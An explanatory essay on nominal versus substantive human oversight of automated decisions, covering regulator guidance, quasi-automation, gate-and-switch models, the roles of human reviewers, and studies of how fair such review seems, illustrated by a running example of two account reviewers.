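# Nominal and substantive human oversight of automated decisions

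## What is human oversight of automated decisions?

Human oversight of automated decisions is the practice of assigning a person to monitor an automated system and giving that person the means to intervene to prevent or correct harm. Organisations use automated systems to assess claims for social benefits, screen job applicants, approve credit and support medical diagnoses. Many of them assign a member of staff, the reviewer, to confirm, change or reject the system's output before or after it takes effect. Some reviewers influence the outcome while others only confirm what the system produced, and it can be hard to tell from outside which is happening.

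The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a working definition of human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): at least one human operator actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The operator must have proper training and enough authority to override the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight is deliberate. An organisation has to designate and train people for the role, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not exercising oversight. The later EDPS *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists overriding, suspending or disregarding an output as the forms of intervention. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's recommendation.

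### Decisions and recommendations

A system makes an automated decision when it takes in information about a case and produces an outcome that takes effect without a person deciding the case. The system doesn't have to use artificial intelligence, and the EDPS counts systems that run on predefined rules as well as those that learn from data. Lawyers often use the term more narrowly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, defines automated decision-making in its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as covering only decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and no meaningful human involvement.

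Many systems issue a recommendation, which a person then accepts or refuses. Engineers call these decision-support systems. In 2017 the police in Durham, in northern England, began using one to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. By the time an officer sees a risk category, the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. A person who accepts the category mainly because a computer produced it adds little to that process. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, coined the term quasi-automation for an otherwise fully automated process in which a human serves only as a rubber stamp. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the decision is automated and to arrange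 oversight accordingly. Whether an output works as a recommendation or a decision therefore depends partly on how people use it.

The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention. In its *What are the ADM safeguards?*, intervention means a review that someone can request after an automated decision, with a real possibility of changing it. Gaube and colleagues sort oversight by the level at which it works. In a hospital that uses software to read scans, a radiologist who corrects one patient's report provides real-time oversight. A developer who monitors the software's accuracy across thousands of patients and retrains it provides systemic oversight, and a compliance officer who enforces legal or contractual duties provides compliance oversight. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because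 the person can still act before the output reaches anyone.

### Gates and switches

Writers usually describe these positions in spatial terms. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists the standard phrases as a human in the loop, on the loop, or in command. These phrases are used loosely. As Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, computer scientists have applied "in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring algorithm. The two affect the outcome very differently, so Baum and Laux replace the spatial terms with a causal question, asking what the process would produce if the person did nothing.

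A person is in the loop if the process would produce nothing without them. Baum and Laux call such a person a gate, which they define as someone without whose contribution no run of the process can yield an effective decision. A person is on the loop if the process would produce its output anyway, but they could step in to prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. Their definition of a switch relies on a default run, the path the process follows when nobody outside it intervenes. Every default run ends in a decision, and at least one other possible run contains an intervention that changes that decision.

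In 2000 the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out levels of automation, ordered by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts by itself. On their scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind. If the operator falls asleep, the process stops at level 5, but at level 6 every suggestion is carried out.

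The same person can be a gate for one process and a switch for another. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, which makes the driver a gate. The driver is a switch for routing, because the car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to play either role, but the driver may be able to set the braking thresholds beforehand. Baum and Laux classify this as anticipatory control, a form of being on the loop in which a person shapes future decisions without intervening in any of them as they occur. They also allow for an asynchronous form, in which someone reads the logs each day or week and corrects how the system behaves from then on.

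When an overseer who could intervene sees a sound decision and leaves it alone, the decision is the same as it would have been without them. Baum and Laux nonetheless hold that much of effective oversight consists of watching without intervening, because the overseer would have intervened if the output had been defective. A day without interventions is therefore poor evidence that nobody was overseeing.

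### Why a mandatory click does not make an overseer

If an organisation requires an employee to click "approve" before any output takes effect, the employee is a gate. Baum and Laux insist that this is true however routine the click becomes, but that someone who clicks without genuine judgement "does not thereby become an overseer". Making the click compulsory does not meet any part of their definition of an overseer, who must be systematically prepared to monitor the process, in a position to do so consciously, and able to intervene where necessary so as to reduce the risks substantially.

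Human oversight can be nominal even when an automated decision can't take effect without an employee's click. An employee who approves everything has no influence on which outcome occurs. A rule that requires a human signature therefore guarantees that someone signs, but not that they influence the outcome.

Baum and Laux go further and claim that oversight always belongs to the switch. They regard a person whose action the process needs in order to run as a component of that process, whereas an overseer looks at it from outside. In ordinary usage, though, a bank officer who must approve each loan and refuses the bad ones is surely overseeing something. Baum and Laux answer that the officer holds both roles, and that designers should guard against this combination because the daily work of moving cases along erodes the distance that criticism requires. They suggest adding an independent overseer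 at a higher level, or having the system display disagreements between the officer's judgement and an outside benchmark. Their definition of oversight is open to dispute, but the practical warning holds even if the definition is rejected.

Neither position guarantees effective oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common view that control in the loop is the strongest and slowest kind, and that it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. A switch fails when the person responsible for it isn't watching. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

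### Nominal and substantive oversight

Oversight is nominal when a person formally reviews a decision but the outcome would stay the same even if the system were wrong. It is substantive when the reviewer's own judgement can change the outcome, and does so when there is reason to. A reviewer who overturned recommendations at random would not be providing substantive oversight, because the changes would not depend on their judgement.

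Human oversight is nominal when reviewers rubber-stamp a system's output, approving it without forming a judgement of the case. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government ran between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, employees were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices. The EDPS reports that investigations found many employees processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Oversight is also nominal when a reviewer forms a careful judgement but cannot act on it, as when a clerk reads the file, concludes that the system has erred and then learns that her manager forbids overrides. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement.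 Nominal oversight is broader because it also includes reviewers who have that capacity but don't use it.

Automation bias is harder to spot, because it can affect people who are trying to review decisions carefully. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

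A judgement can be more or less the reviewer's own. Baum and Laux propose asking whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means. A judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the case file and her own legal reasoning could have, but a surgeon who perceives the edges of a tumour only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. An intermediate case is a clinician who has worked with a predictive model for so long that she has come to see danger the way the model represents it. She can still override an alert, but it is less certain that she can notice what the model systematically misses, which an independent check is meant to catch.

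The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. It is clearer to treat whether oversight is substantive and whether it improves decisions as separate questions. A reviewer who studies each case with full authority can still misjudge it and overturn a sound recommendation, so whether such reviewers improve decisions on balance has to be measured.

### A thousand accounts

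For example, an online platform runs a system that checks 1,000 accounts for breaches of the platform's rules and recommends closing each account or keeping it open. Of these recommendations, 980 are right and 20 are wrong. A wrong recommendation may be to close the account of someone who broke no rule, or to keep open one that a fraudster is using. The platform requires a reviewer to confirm each recommendation before it takes effect.

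Ruth and Paul both review automated recommendations to close or keep accounts. They have the same job title, the same screen and the same confirm and reject buttons. Ruth opens the account, reads the posts or payments that led to the recommendation, compares them with the rule and makes up her mind before pressing a button. Paul reads only the recommendation, "close" or "keep", and presses confirm.

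Paul and Ruth are both gates, so if Paul stays at home, his 1,000 recommendations sit in the queue. But if the platform replaced him with a few lines of code that confirmed every recommendation automatically, every account would end up exactly as it does now, including the 20 mistakes. Replacing Ruth with the same code would change the results in those of the 20 cases where she would have caught the error, and in any sound recommendations she would have overturned by mistake. It is therefore more useful to compare a reviewer with the system acting alone on its own recommendations than with an unattended queue, which would overstate Paul's contribution.

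The platform's records distinguish Ruth from Paul much less clearly. Each entry shows a name, a time and the button pressed, and most of Ruth's entries match Paul's, since even a reviewer who caught every error would confirm 980 times. Kasneci and Kasneci note that a run of unchanged approvals may come from a strong model or from ceremonial review. If a batch contained no system errors and Ruth made no mistakes, her decisions would be identical to Paul's. Her oversight would still be substantive and his nominal, because they would have acted differently had the system been wrong.

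Suppose the platform now changes one setting, so that each recommendation takes effect after 24 hours unless the reviewer objects. Ruth goes on working as before, but Paul could stop coming to work without making any account holder better or worse off.

In either arrangement, the platform can truthfully tell a regulator or an angry customer that it employs a person to review every account. Legislators and companies both present human review as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Humanwashing* (2026) describes the promise of a "human in the loop" as one of AI developers' most popular answers to public concern. If the reviewer is Paul, people believe they have a protection that they lack, so they have less reason to test the system itself or look for another remedy. Employers can also be mistaken about their own arrangements. In *Recruitment rewired*,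 the ICO found that many employers who automate recruitment were likely relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement. Many of the organisations had believed that a human was in the loop, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley.

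## What is quasi-automation?

Paul's work is a simple example of quasi-automation, in which a person only rubber-stamps an otherwise automated process. The cases Wagner (2019) used to introduce the term in *Liable, but Not in Control?* are more complicated, because the people in them may be trying to do the job properly.

### Wagner's three cases

Wagner begins with self-driving cars. When he wrote, the law typically still required companies to keep a human driver in the car, who was supposed to take over if something went wrong. According to research he cites, drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Many emergencies are over sooner. Drivers also find the car's mistakes hard to predict because they differ from human ones. Software tends to misidentify objects, while people tend to lose concentration. Wagner concludes that the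 driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable after an accident.

At borders, police use software that combines airline passenger records with other data, such as social media data bought from private companies, to estimate how likely a passenger is to be a criminal. Officers choose the probability above which they search people, and in theory they can ignore any individual result. Wagner thinks they are highly unlikely to do so. According to Frontex, the EU's border agency, guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. Police forces also use the searches to calibrate the software, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. Some officers can adjust the system after a search, for instance by adding whether a passenger paid in cash, but this only affects later searches. Wagner's evidence that officers follow every lead is thin because it rests partly on conversations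 with people who know the systems.

Wagner's last case is Facebook, which employed contractors to review images and posts that users had complained about. Some worked in the Philippines, handling thousands of items a day for a few dollars an hour. One algorithm chose the items, and another checked the contractors' answers for consistency. Wagner argues that Facebook included the contractors partly to suggest that humans were in charge, though he concedes that they may also have done work that software couldn't yet do.

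That concession weakens the example. A moderator whose answer determines whether a photograph stays online isn't rubber-stamping, even if she has only a few seconds to choose. The driver isn't either, because he approves nothing. In Baum and Laux's terms, he is a switch without enough time to act. In all three cases, a person formally answers for outcomes they have little power over. That description is broader than Wagner's definition.

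### The gap in the rules

Some legal rules apply only when no human takes part in a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, restricts significant decisions that are fully automated and requires safeguards for them. Wagner warned that companies could avoid these rules, including any right to an explanation, by adding a person to the process. European data protection authorities had noticed the same problem and said in their 2017 guidance that a token gesture does not count as human intervention.

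Wagner blames the gap on what he calls binary liability, the assumption that either a human or a machine must be at fault. If the law treats the employee as the decider, the organisation has little reason to change the software that produced the decision. He proposes extending the rules for full automation to quasi-automation. A token human would then bring no legal benefit, and he hopes that employers would respond by giving staff more time, training and authority. He suggests seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

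- Time. The less time a person has for the task, the more likely it is that the process is quasi-automated.
- Qualification. The same is true the less qualified the person is.
- Liability. The more legal liability the person bears for failures, the more likely it is that the organisation included them to bear it.
- Support. Psychological and other support for demanding work counts against quasi-automation.
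- Adaptation. A process is more quasi-automated the more the person has to adapt to the system, instead of the system serving the person.
- Information. The person must have access to everything relevant to a correct decision.
- Agency. The person must have the authority to change the decision and must regularly do so.

Wagner gives no weights or thresholds, so the criteria can be grounds for suspecting quasi-automation but can't establish it. Most of them describe working conditions, and good conditions don't prove that anyone is exercising judgement. Paul could have an hour for each account, a law degree and every file, and still press confirm without reading. Liability is evidence of why an organisation employs someone, but a surgeon is fully in control and still bears a great deal of it.

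Only the agency criterion concerns what the person does, and Wagner makes it too strict. He holds that a person who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has insufficient agency. Ruth would fail that test, since she has reason to disagree in only 20 of her 1,000 cases.

### How a formal decider loses control

In the later editorial *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask what options and data a person has and whether that person has enough time. These questions apply once a case has reached the person, but much of the outcome may be fixed before then.

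A reviewer has no control over cases that the system doesn't show her. According to Wagner, whether a Facebook complaint reached a human depended partly on the number of complaints, their urgency and whether the press had picked up the story. Anecdotal reports suggested that dozens of users had to complain before anyone looked. This selection limits which mistakes a reviewer can correct. Suppose that 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations in Ruth's batch would close innocent people's accounts, and the other 12 would keep fraudsters' accounts open. If the platform sends her only the proposed closures, she can correct at most 8 errors, however carefully she works.

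When a case does arrive, the system frames it by giving Ruth only two options, "close" or "keep". If she concludes that a warning would be enough, or that a thief has taken over the account and the owner needs help, neither option matches her judgement. She has to pick the nearest one, and the platform will record it as her free choice.

The system also sets a default, which is what happens if the reviewer does nothing or has no firm opinion. The default can be a technical setting or an expectation. Wagner asks whether a border officer who receives a passenger's name has to treat it as a tip and investigate. If so, searching is the default. An officer who lets the passenger through may have to justify it later, while one who carries out a pointless search can say the software suggested it.

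Finally, earlier stages may leave a human little to decide. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) discusses this problem as multi-stage profiling, in which some stages of a process may be automated and others manual. For example, an employer receives 1,000 job applications. Software rejects 900 and ranks the other 100, and a manager interviews the top ten and hires one. The manager has a real choice, so the employer can say that a human makes every hiring decision, but no human considered the 900 rejected applicants. Binns and Veale call this selective automation, in which some people may get an automated decision although the process as a whole has adequate human input. Automation at an early stage can also rule out later outcomes. The applicants ranked 11th to 100th have not formally been rejected, but the manager does not interview them.

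Binns and Veale identify further difficulties in applying the GDPR to such a process. It is unclear whether the ranking is itself a decision or only preparation for the manager's. It is also unclear whether a stage counts as significant because of its potential effects or only because of its actual ones. A low ranking might have prevented an applicant from getting the job, but it did no harm if the manager hired her anyway. A Dutch court faced a similar problem with SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court accepted that submitting a risk report about someone had a significant effect, but left open whether this was an automated decision.

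Binns and Veale also warn that attention to the final step distracts from the earlier ones. In a 2022 review of their article for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt considered this perhaps their most significant point, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to the person at the end. Binns and Veale expect courts and regulators to have trouble finding a clear, fair and consistent interpretation for many realistic processes.

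### Apparent and actual involvement

People outside an organisation rarely see any of these stages. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, therefore separate whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. By "in the loop" they mean that a machine first sorts the cases and a human then has some meaningful influence over particular ones. The two questions give four combinations:

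| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to be | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk delivers a result that she can't change |
| No human appears to be | Faux automation: a remote worker steers a robot that seems to drive itself | Full automation: a lottery draws a winner |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates part of an older object but no longer serves the original function, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the idea to a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who tells a driver that her insurance card must be on paper, with no exceptions. The driver sees a human and assumes that a good argument might help, but she has no real opportunity to appeal because the clerk has no authority to depart from the rules.

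Brennan-Marquez and colleagues equate skeuomorphic humanity with quasi-automation, but the two only overlap. A chatbot that passes for a person is skeuomorphic, yet no employee rubber-stamps its output. An organisation can also employ people to rubber-stamp decisions in a back office that its customers never hear about, so nobody outside thinks a human decided.

Faux automation is the reverse case, in which hidden people do work that seems automatic. Delivery robots on UC Berkeley's campus appeared to find their own way, but workers in Colombia sent them directions every five to ten seconds. Google's Duplex, which phones businesses to book appointments, combined both illusions. In its first demonstrations, it sounded human and didn't disclose that it was a machine. Google later admitted that humans started about 25% of the calls and intervened in about 15% of the rest, so people took part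 in roughly 36% of all calls.

Hiding human work misdirects complaints, since users who think an algorithm removed their post may demand less automation when a contractor made the mistake. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues treat content moderation as faux automation because reviewers have to interpret rules and context in ways that software can't, whereas Wagner treats it as quasi-automation. Each is right about a different part of the work, so neither label fits the platform as a whole. A moderator can decide what happens to the photograph in front of her, but not which photographs she sees or how long she gets to review them.

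### A formal version

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to define how much a person can contribute. It starts from the oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source called the oracle a question, and continue with the answer. The developer writes the program, and the human is the oracle. The human doesn't have to be consistent or correct. A question counts as a "real query" only if at least two possible answers leave different sets of possible outputs. A program that asks for someone's opinion and then ignores it has made no real query. The option of stopping the program doesn't count either.

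In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries to the person. Given an input x, it computes the same output g(x) whoever is watching, and the person can only let it proceed or stop it. An example is a route planner that offers a single route, which the user can only accept or reject. Because the person is mostly passive, they are prone to fatigue, automation bias and reluctance to intervene. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this set-up with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and it warned the driver, who had been looking down, only 0.2 seconds before impact. Calling this trivial monitoring is debatable, since the driver could have steered as well as braked, but the warning came too late for her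 to do either.

In endpoint action, there is only one real query, and it comes at the end. The program turns x into a question q(x), and the person's answer, f(q(x)), is the final output. The route planner now offers several routes and the driver picks one. Because the output depends on that one answer, this set-up fails when the question is incomplete or the person has too little time or training to answer it. When Notre-Dame cathedral caught fire in April 2019, the alarm system sent the message "fire", without the exact location, to an employee on his third day on the job. A guard checked the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

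In involved interaction, the program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance, and each answer can affect what it asks next. A driver might tell the planner that he wants to visit his sister, answer questions about dates and luggage, and end up with advice to take the train. He can bring in his own priorities at several points and notice a problem halfway through. But people tire over a long exchange, their biases can accumulate, and many small interactions may barely change the output while giving an impression of close involvement. Failures also become harder to trace to a particular contribution.

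Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. They argue that a program that can repeatedly question a person, who acts as its oracle, can solve more problems than one that can ask the same person only once. This theoretical result concerns what such a program can compute and doesn't establish that people catch more errors in practice. The number of questions is also a poor measure of the person's influence. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that answering 20 yes-or-no questions fixed in advance is equivalent to making one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) options, although a person could manage only the questions.

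Trivial monitoring and nominal oversight are different. Someone who can only stop a process may still save a life by doing so, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that this is a crucial safety role. And endpoint action can be entirely nominal. Ruth and Paul both have a real query, because rejecting a recommendation to close an account keeps it open, but Paul never uses his. Chiodo and colleagues describe a similar case, a bank that "slipped back" into trivial monitoring by just following an outside company's credit scores. They classify the bank by what its staff did, but they define a real query by what a person could do. It is clearer to treat the class as the upper limit that the design places on a person's influence, and to examine separately how much of that influence the person uses.

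### A kind of system or a matter of degree?

Most of Wagner's criteria for quasi-automation are matters of degree, although his definition makes it sound like a distinct kind of system. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues likewise note that a human can be more or less in the loop. Quasi-automation can usefully be described either as a distinct kind of system or as a matter of degree, depending on whether the description applies to one decision or to many.

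When the system gives a wrong output, the reviewer either would override it or would not. Over many decisions, the reviewer has a catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. Paul's is zero, which puts him at the low end of the continuum. A colleague who catches 1 error in 20 is so close to him that it would be odd to call her work a different kind of process, so any line between quasi-automation and weak oversight is a convention.

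A reviewer can also rubber-stamp some cases and not others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 account holders write in a language Ruth can't read, and that she confirms whatever the system recommends for them. If 5 of the 20 errors fall in that group and she catches the other 15, her overall catch rate is 75%, but her rate for that group is zero, and the outcomes for those 100 people would be the same if Paul had reviewed their accounts. Binns and Veale's selective automation can therefore occur with a single reviewer and no earlier stage that filters people out. The term quasi-automation describes a set of decisions more accurately than it describes a whole system or a person's job.

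## What is the human reviewer for?

We can't judge whether oversight works until we know its purpose. So far we have considered Ruth a better reviewer than Paul because she changes wrong outcomes and he doesn't, which assumes that the platform employs them to catch errors. The platform may also want someone to explain closures to account holders, or to answer for a closure that turns out to be unlawful, and Ruth's skill at spotting errors doesn't make her good at either job.

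According to Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, lawmakers who want a person in the process rarely say what that person should achieve. The three legal scholars list nine possible roles, which can overlap:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the outcomes | An official checks fraud findings before the agency acts on them |
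| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes control from the autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | A manager explains a dismissal |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person judged | A judge hears a defendant before sentencing |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A doctor answers for a treatment that software recommended |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | An employee's presence satisfies a regulator |
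| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | Keep a job | A profession insists that its members stay involved |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users | A clerk enters an applicant's details and passes on the result |

A person can succeed in some of these roles without exercising any judgement. If a regulator requires human approval of each trade in order to slow the market down, a trader who approves everything after a minute's delay does what the regulator wanted. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are mainly stand-ins.

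Correction, reasons, dignity and accountability are more demanding purposes, and most serious defences of human review rest on at least one of them. Whether review changes the outcome when the system is wrong is a direct test of correction, and nominal oversight fails it. Review can also be nominal with respect to the other three purposes, but in different ways.

### Correcting errors

Crootof and colleagues divide correction into three tasks: fixing factual mistakes, adapting a generally sound output to unusual circumstances, and countering bias. Their example of a factual failure is MIDAS, software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't respond, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these fully automated findings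 were wrong, as were 44% of the findings that a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure what the reviewers contributed, and even with review the error rate was high. After a class action, the state nevertheless promised to involve a human in every fraud determination.

People can also know things that the data don't contain. Software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite a system that classified pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because doctors had given them much better care, so a hospital that relied on the classification alone might have withheld the care that kept them alive.

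There is some evidence that human reviewers can reduce bias. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared the decisions of staff who used an algorithm with those the algorithm would have made alone. The staff's decisions about whom to investigate showed smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status. The algorithm-only results were calculated rather than observed, because no agency left the decisions to the algorithm.

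In all these examples, better software might make the reviewer unnecessary. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that the reviewer would still have a purpose, because only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. This is the idea that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to or generalisation from previous cases. A system that learns from past cases treats a new case according to its resemblance to old ones, and greater accuracy only makes it better at generalising.

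Suppose an account on Ruth's platform posts dozens of wartime propaganda posters. Nearly all similar accounts belong to extremists, so a system that closes them might be right 99 times in 100. But this one belongs to a museum, and Ruth can consider whether this particular account breaks the rule.

Critics can reply that people generalise too. Ruth recognises a museum because she has seen museums before. And if officials decided every case without comparing it to others, they would treat similar people differently. Crootof and colleagues warn that when individual tailoring becomes the default, a system loses consistency and efficiency, and also accuracy if the human introduces errors. Binns's argument is therefore more persuasive as a reason to review exceptional cases than as a reason to review every case from scratch.

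A reviewer can correct some kinds of error while providing only nominal oversight of others. An official who checks whether the software applied its criteria correctly may catch a mistyped income, but he does nothing for individual justice if he never asks whether those criteria suit the claimant.

### Giving reasons

A prisoner who is refused parole needs to know why in order to accept or contest the decision. Drawing on the legal theorist Lawrence Solum, Crootof and colleagues argue that a legal system is legitimate partly because people get to tell their own story. People can do this only if they know the competing story that officials relied on. A human can give reasons for her decisions, but some machine-learning models are so complex that even their designers can't explain a particular output.

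Reviewers can only give reasons for their own decisions. If Paul confirms an output that he doesn't understand and then writes an explanation, he is guessing why the system produced it. Crootof and colleagues call this little more than post hoc rationalisation. They cite French administrative law as an example of a rule that requires someone to understand and explain the basis of the recommendation. Giving an invented reason can do more harm than giving none. If Paul tells an account holder that the platform closed her account for spam, she will collect evidence that she sent no spam, although the software may have reacted to something else.

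One way to detect nominal reasons is to imagine that the system had reached the same result on different grounds. If the reviewer would have written the same explanation, the recipient learns nothing from it about why she lost her account. Ruth avoids this problem when she reads the posts and forms her own view, because she can then give her own reasons for closing the account, even if the software's are unknown.

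It is less clear that a person has to deliver the reasons. A simple rule-based system can show which condition an applicant failed to meet, perhaps more reliably than a tired official. The case for a human is stronger when the applicant wants to question the explanation or argue that the condition shouldn't apply to her.

### Respecting the person judged

Some European lawyers regard an automated decision on an important matter as an insult to the person, even if it is correct. Lee Bygrave, a scholar of data protection law, worries that people with power will come to see only a person's "data shadow", the image of them in official records, instead of the person. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this argument for human review. In the strong version, a human decision is inherently more humane, while in the weak version the human reviewer matters because of what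 she does, such as listening to the person or giving them a chance to object.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make the best case for the strong version. They argue that equality requires the person who decides to be someone who could end up in the place of the person affected, and that this matters whatever the outcome. A judge could one day be a defendant, unlike a program. A review in Jotwell argues similarly that bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead with someone who can viscerally understand what prison or the loss of benefits means. It adds a demanding condition from American case law, that "the one who hears must be the one who decides."

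In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds the usual justifications too weak to support a general right of this kind, and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. European law has embraced a right to a human decision and American law is moving the same way, especially in criminal justice, but Huq observes that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. His doubts are most damaging to the strong version. A human official with 12 seconds per file may treat people as objects too, and a claimant might feel more respected by a program that pays her the right amount than by a person who doesn't. Huq's alternative is a less complete answer to the weak version, because a well-calibrated decision may be correct and still leave the claimant with nobody to plead with.

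It is hard to believe that the mere presence of a human confers dignity. If it did, no reviewer could be nominal for this purpose, and Paul would be respecting 1,000 people by pressing a button. The weak version gives a better test, which is whether the reviewer takes any notice of the person. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji's central question is whether the person judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

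The Jotwell review implies that the person who listens must also have power over the outcome, but a case described by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suggests otherwise. In 2019, a doctor appeared on a robot's video screen to tell a family that a patient was dying. The family didn't dispute the prognosis but objected to how they heard it. A nurse sitting at the bedside could have treated the patient with more respect without having any influence on the prognosis. But people facing prison or eviction want to change what happens, and a sympathetic listener who can't help may add to the insult.

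### Making someone answerable

If no human were responsible for the final decision, officials could hand their hardest choices to software and blame it for the results. Crootof and colleagues accept that it can be legitimate to hold a reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make that decision. A doctor who uses software as one source of advice and is free to ignore it is a good example. Because she may have to defend her choice, she also has a reason to think it through.

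The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish points out that responsibility often falls on people who don't meet these conditions. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and installed it. The driver in Wagner's self-driving car example, who is liable but can't react in time, is in this position.

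In August 2017, the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let the crew accidentally transfer steering between stations. The notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. Crootof and colleagues report that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology has faced any known consequences. The captain made choices that contributed to the accident, but blaming him alone left much of what caused it uncorrected.

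A reviewer is nominal for accountability if she answers for a decision that she had no real opportunity to change. Such a reviewer can be worse than none, because the organisation can dismiss her, hire a replacement under the same targets and carry on. Without anyone employed to take the blame, an injured person would have to ask who designed the process. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Schwemer and Koivisto find EU law unclear on whether the mere presence of a human is supposed to imply accountability or is largely symbolic.

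### Does a human make a decision seem fairer?

Organisations also have a practical reason to care whether their decisions seem fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia note in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people obey the law partly because they consider it fair. Psychologists and lawyers have therefore tested whether involving a human makes automated decisions seem fairer, and some of their results bear on whether a nominal human would be enough.

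Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, recruited 1,598 Americans online and randomly assigned each of them to one of four procedures. The participants read how officials would use the procedure to predict crime, admit students to a school and place refugees, then rated its fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). They didn't learn the outcome of any case. The average ratings were:

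- 5.20 when a human always made her own analysis alongside the algorithm's
- 4.89 when a human decided without an algorithm
- 4.84 when a human had the final say but usually relied on the algorithm alone
- 4.64 when the algorithm decided and nobody could override it

The difference between 4.89 and 4.84 wasn't statistically significant. People rated a process in which the human usually just followed the machine about as highly as one in which the human did all the work. They rated the first process only 0.2 points higher than full automation. Participants thought the procedure with high human involvement was the most accurate, which partly explains its lead. Their dislike of full automation had little to do with accuracy.

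This doesn't quite show that a nominal reviewer looks as fair as a substantive one. Participants knew that the human with low involvement would sometimes study a case herself, and they still preferred the human who always did. But they were judging descriptions, and an organisation that employs Paul is unlikely to tell the public that he reads nothing. If it says he does his own analysis, people have no reason to rate him below Ruth.

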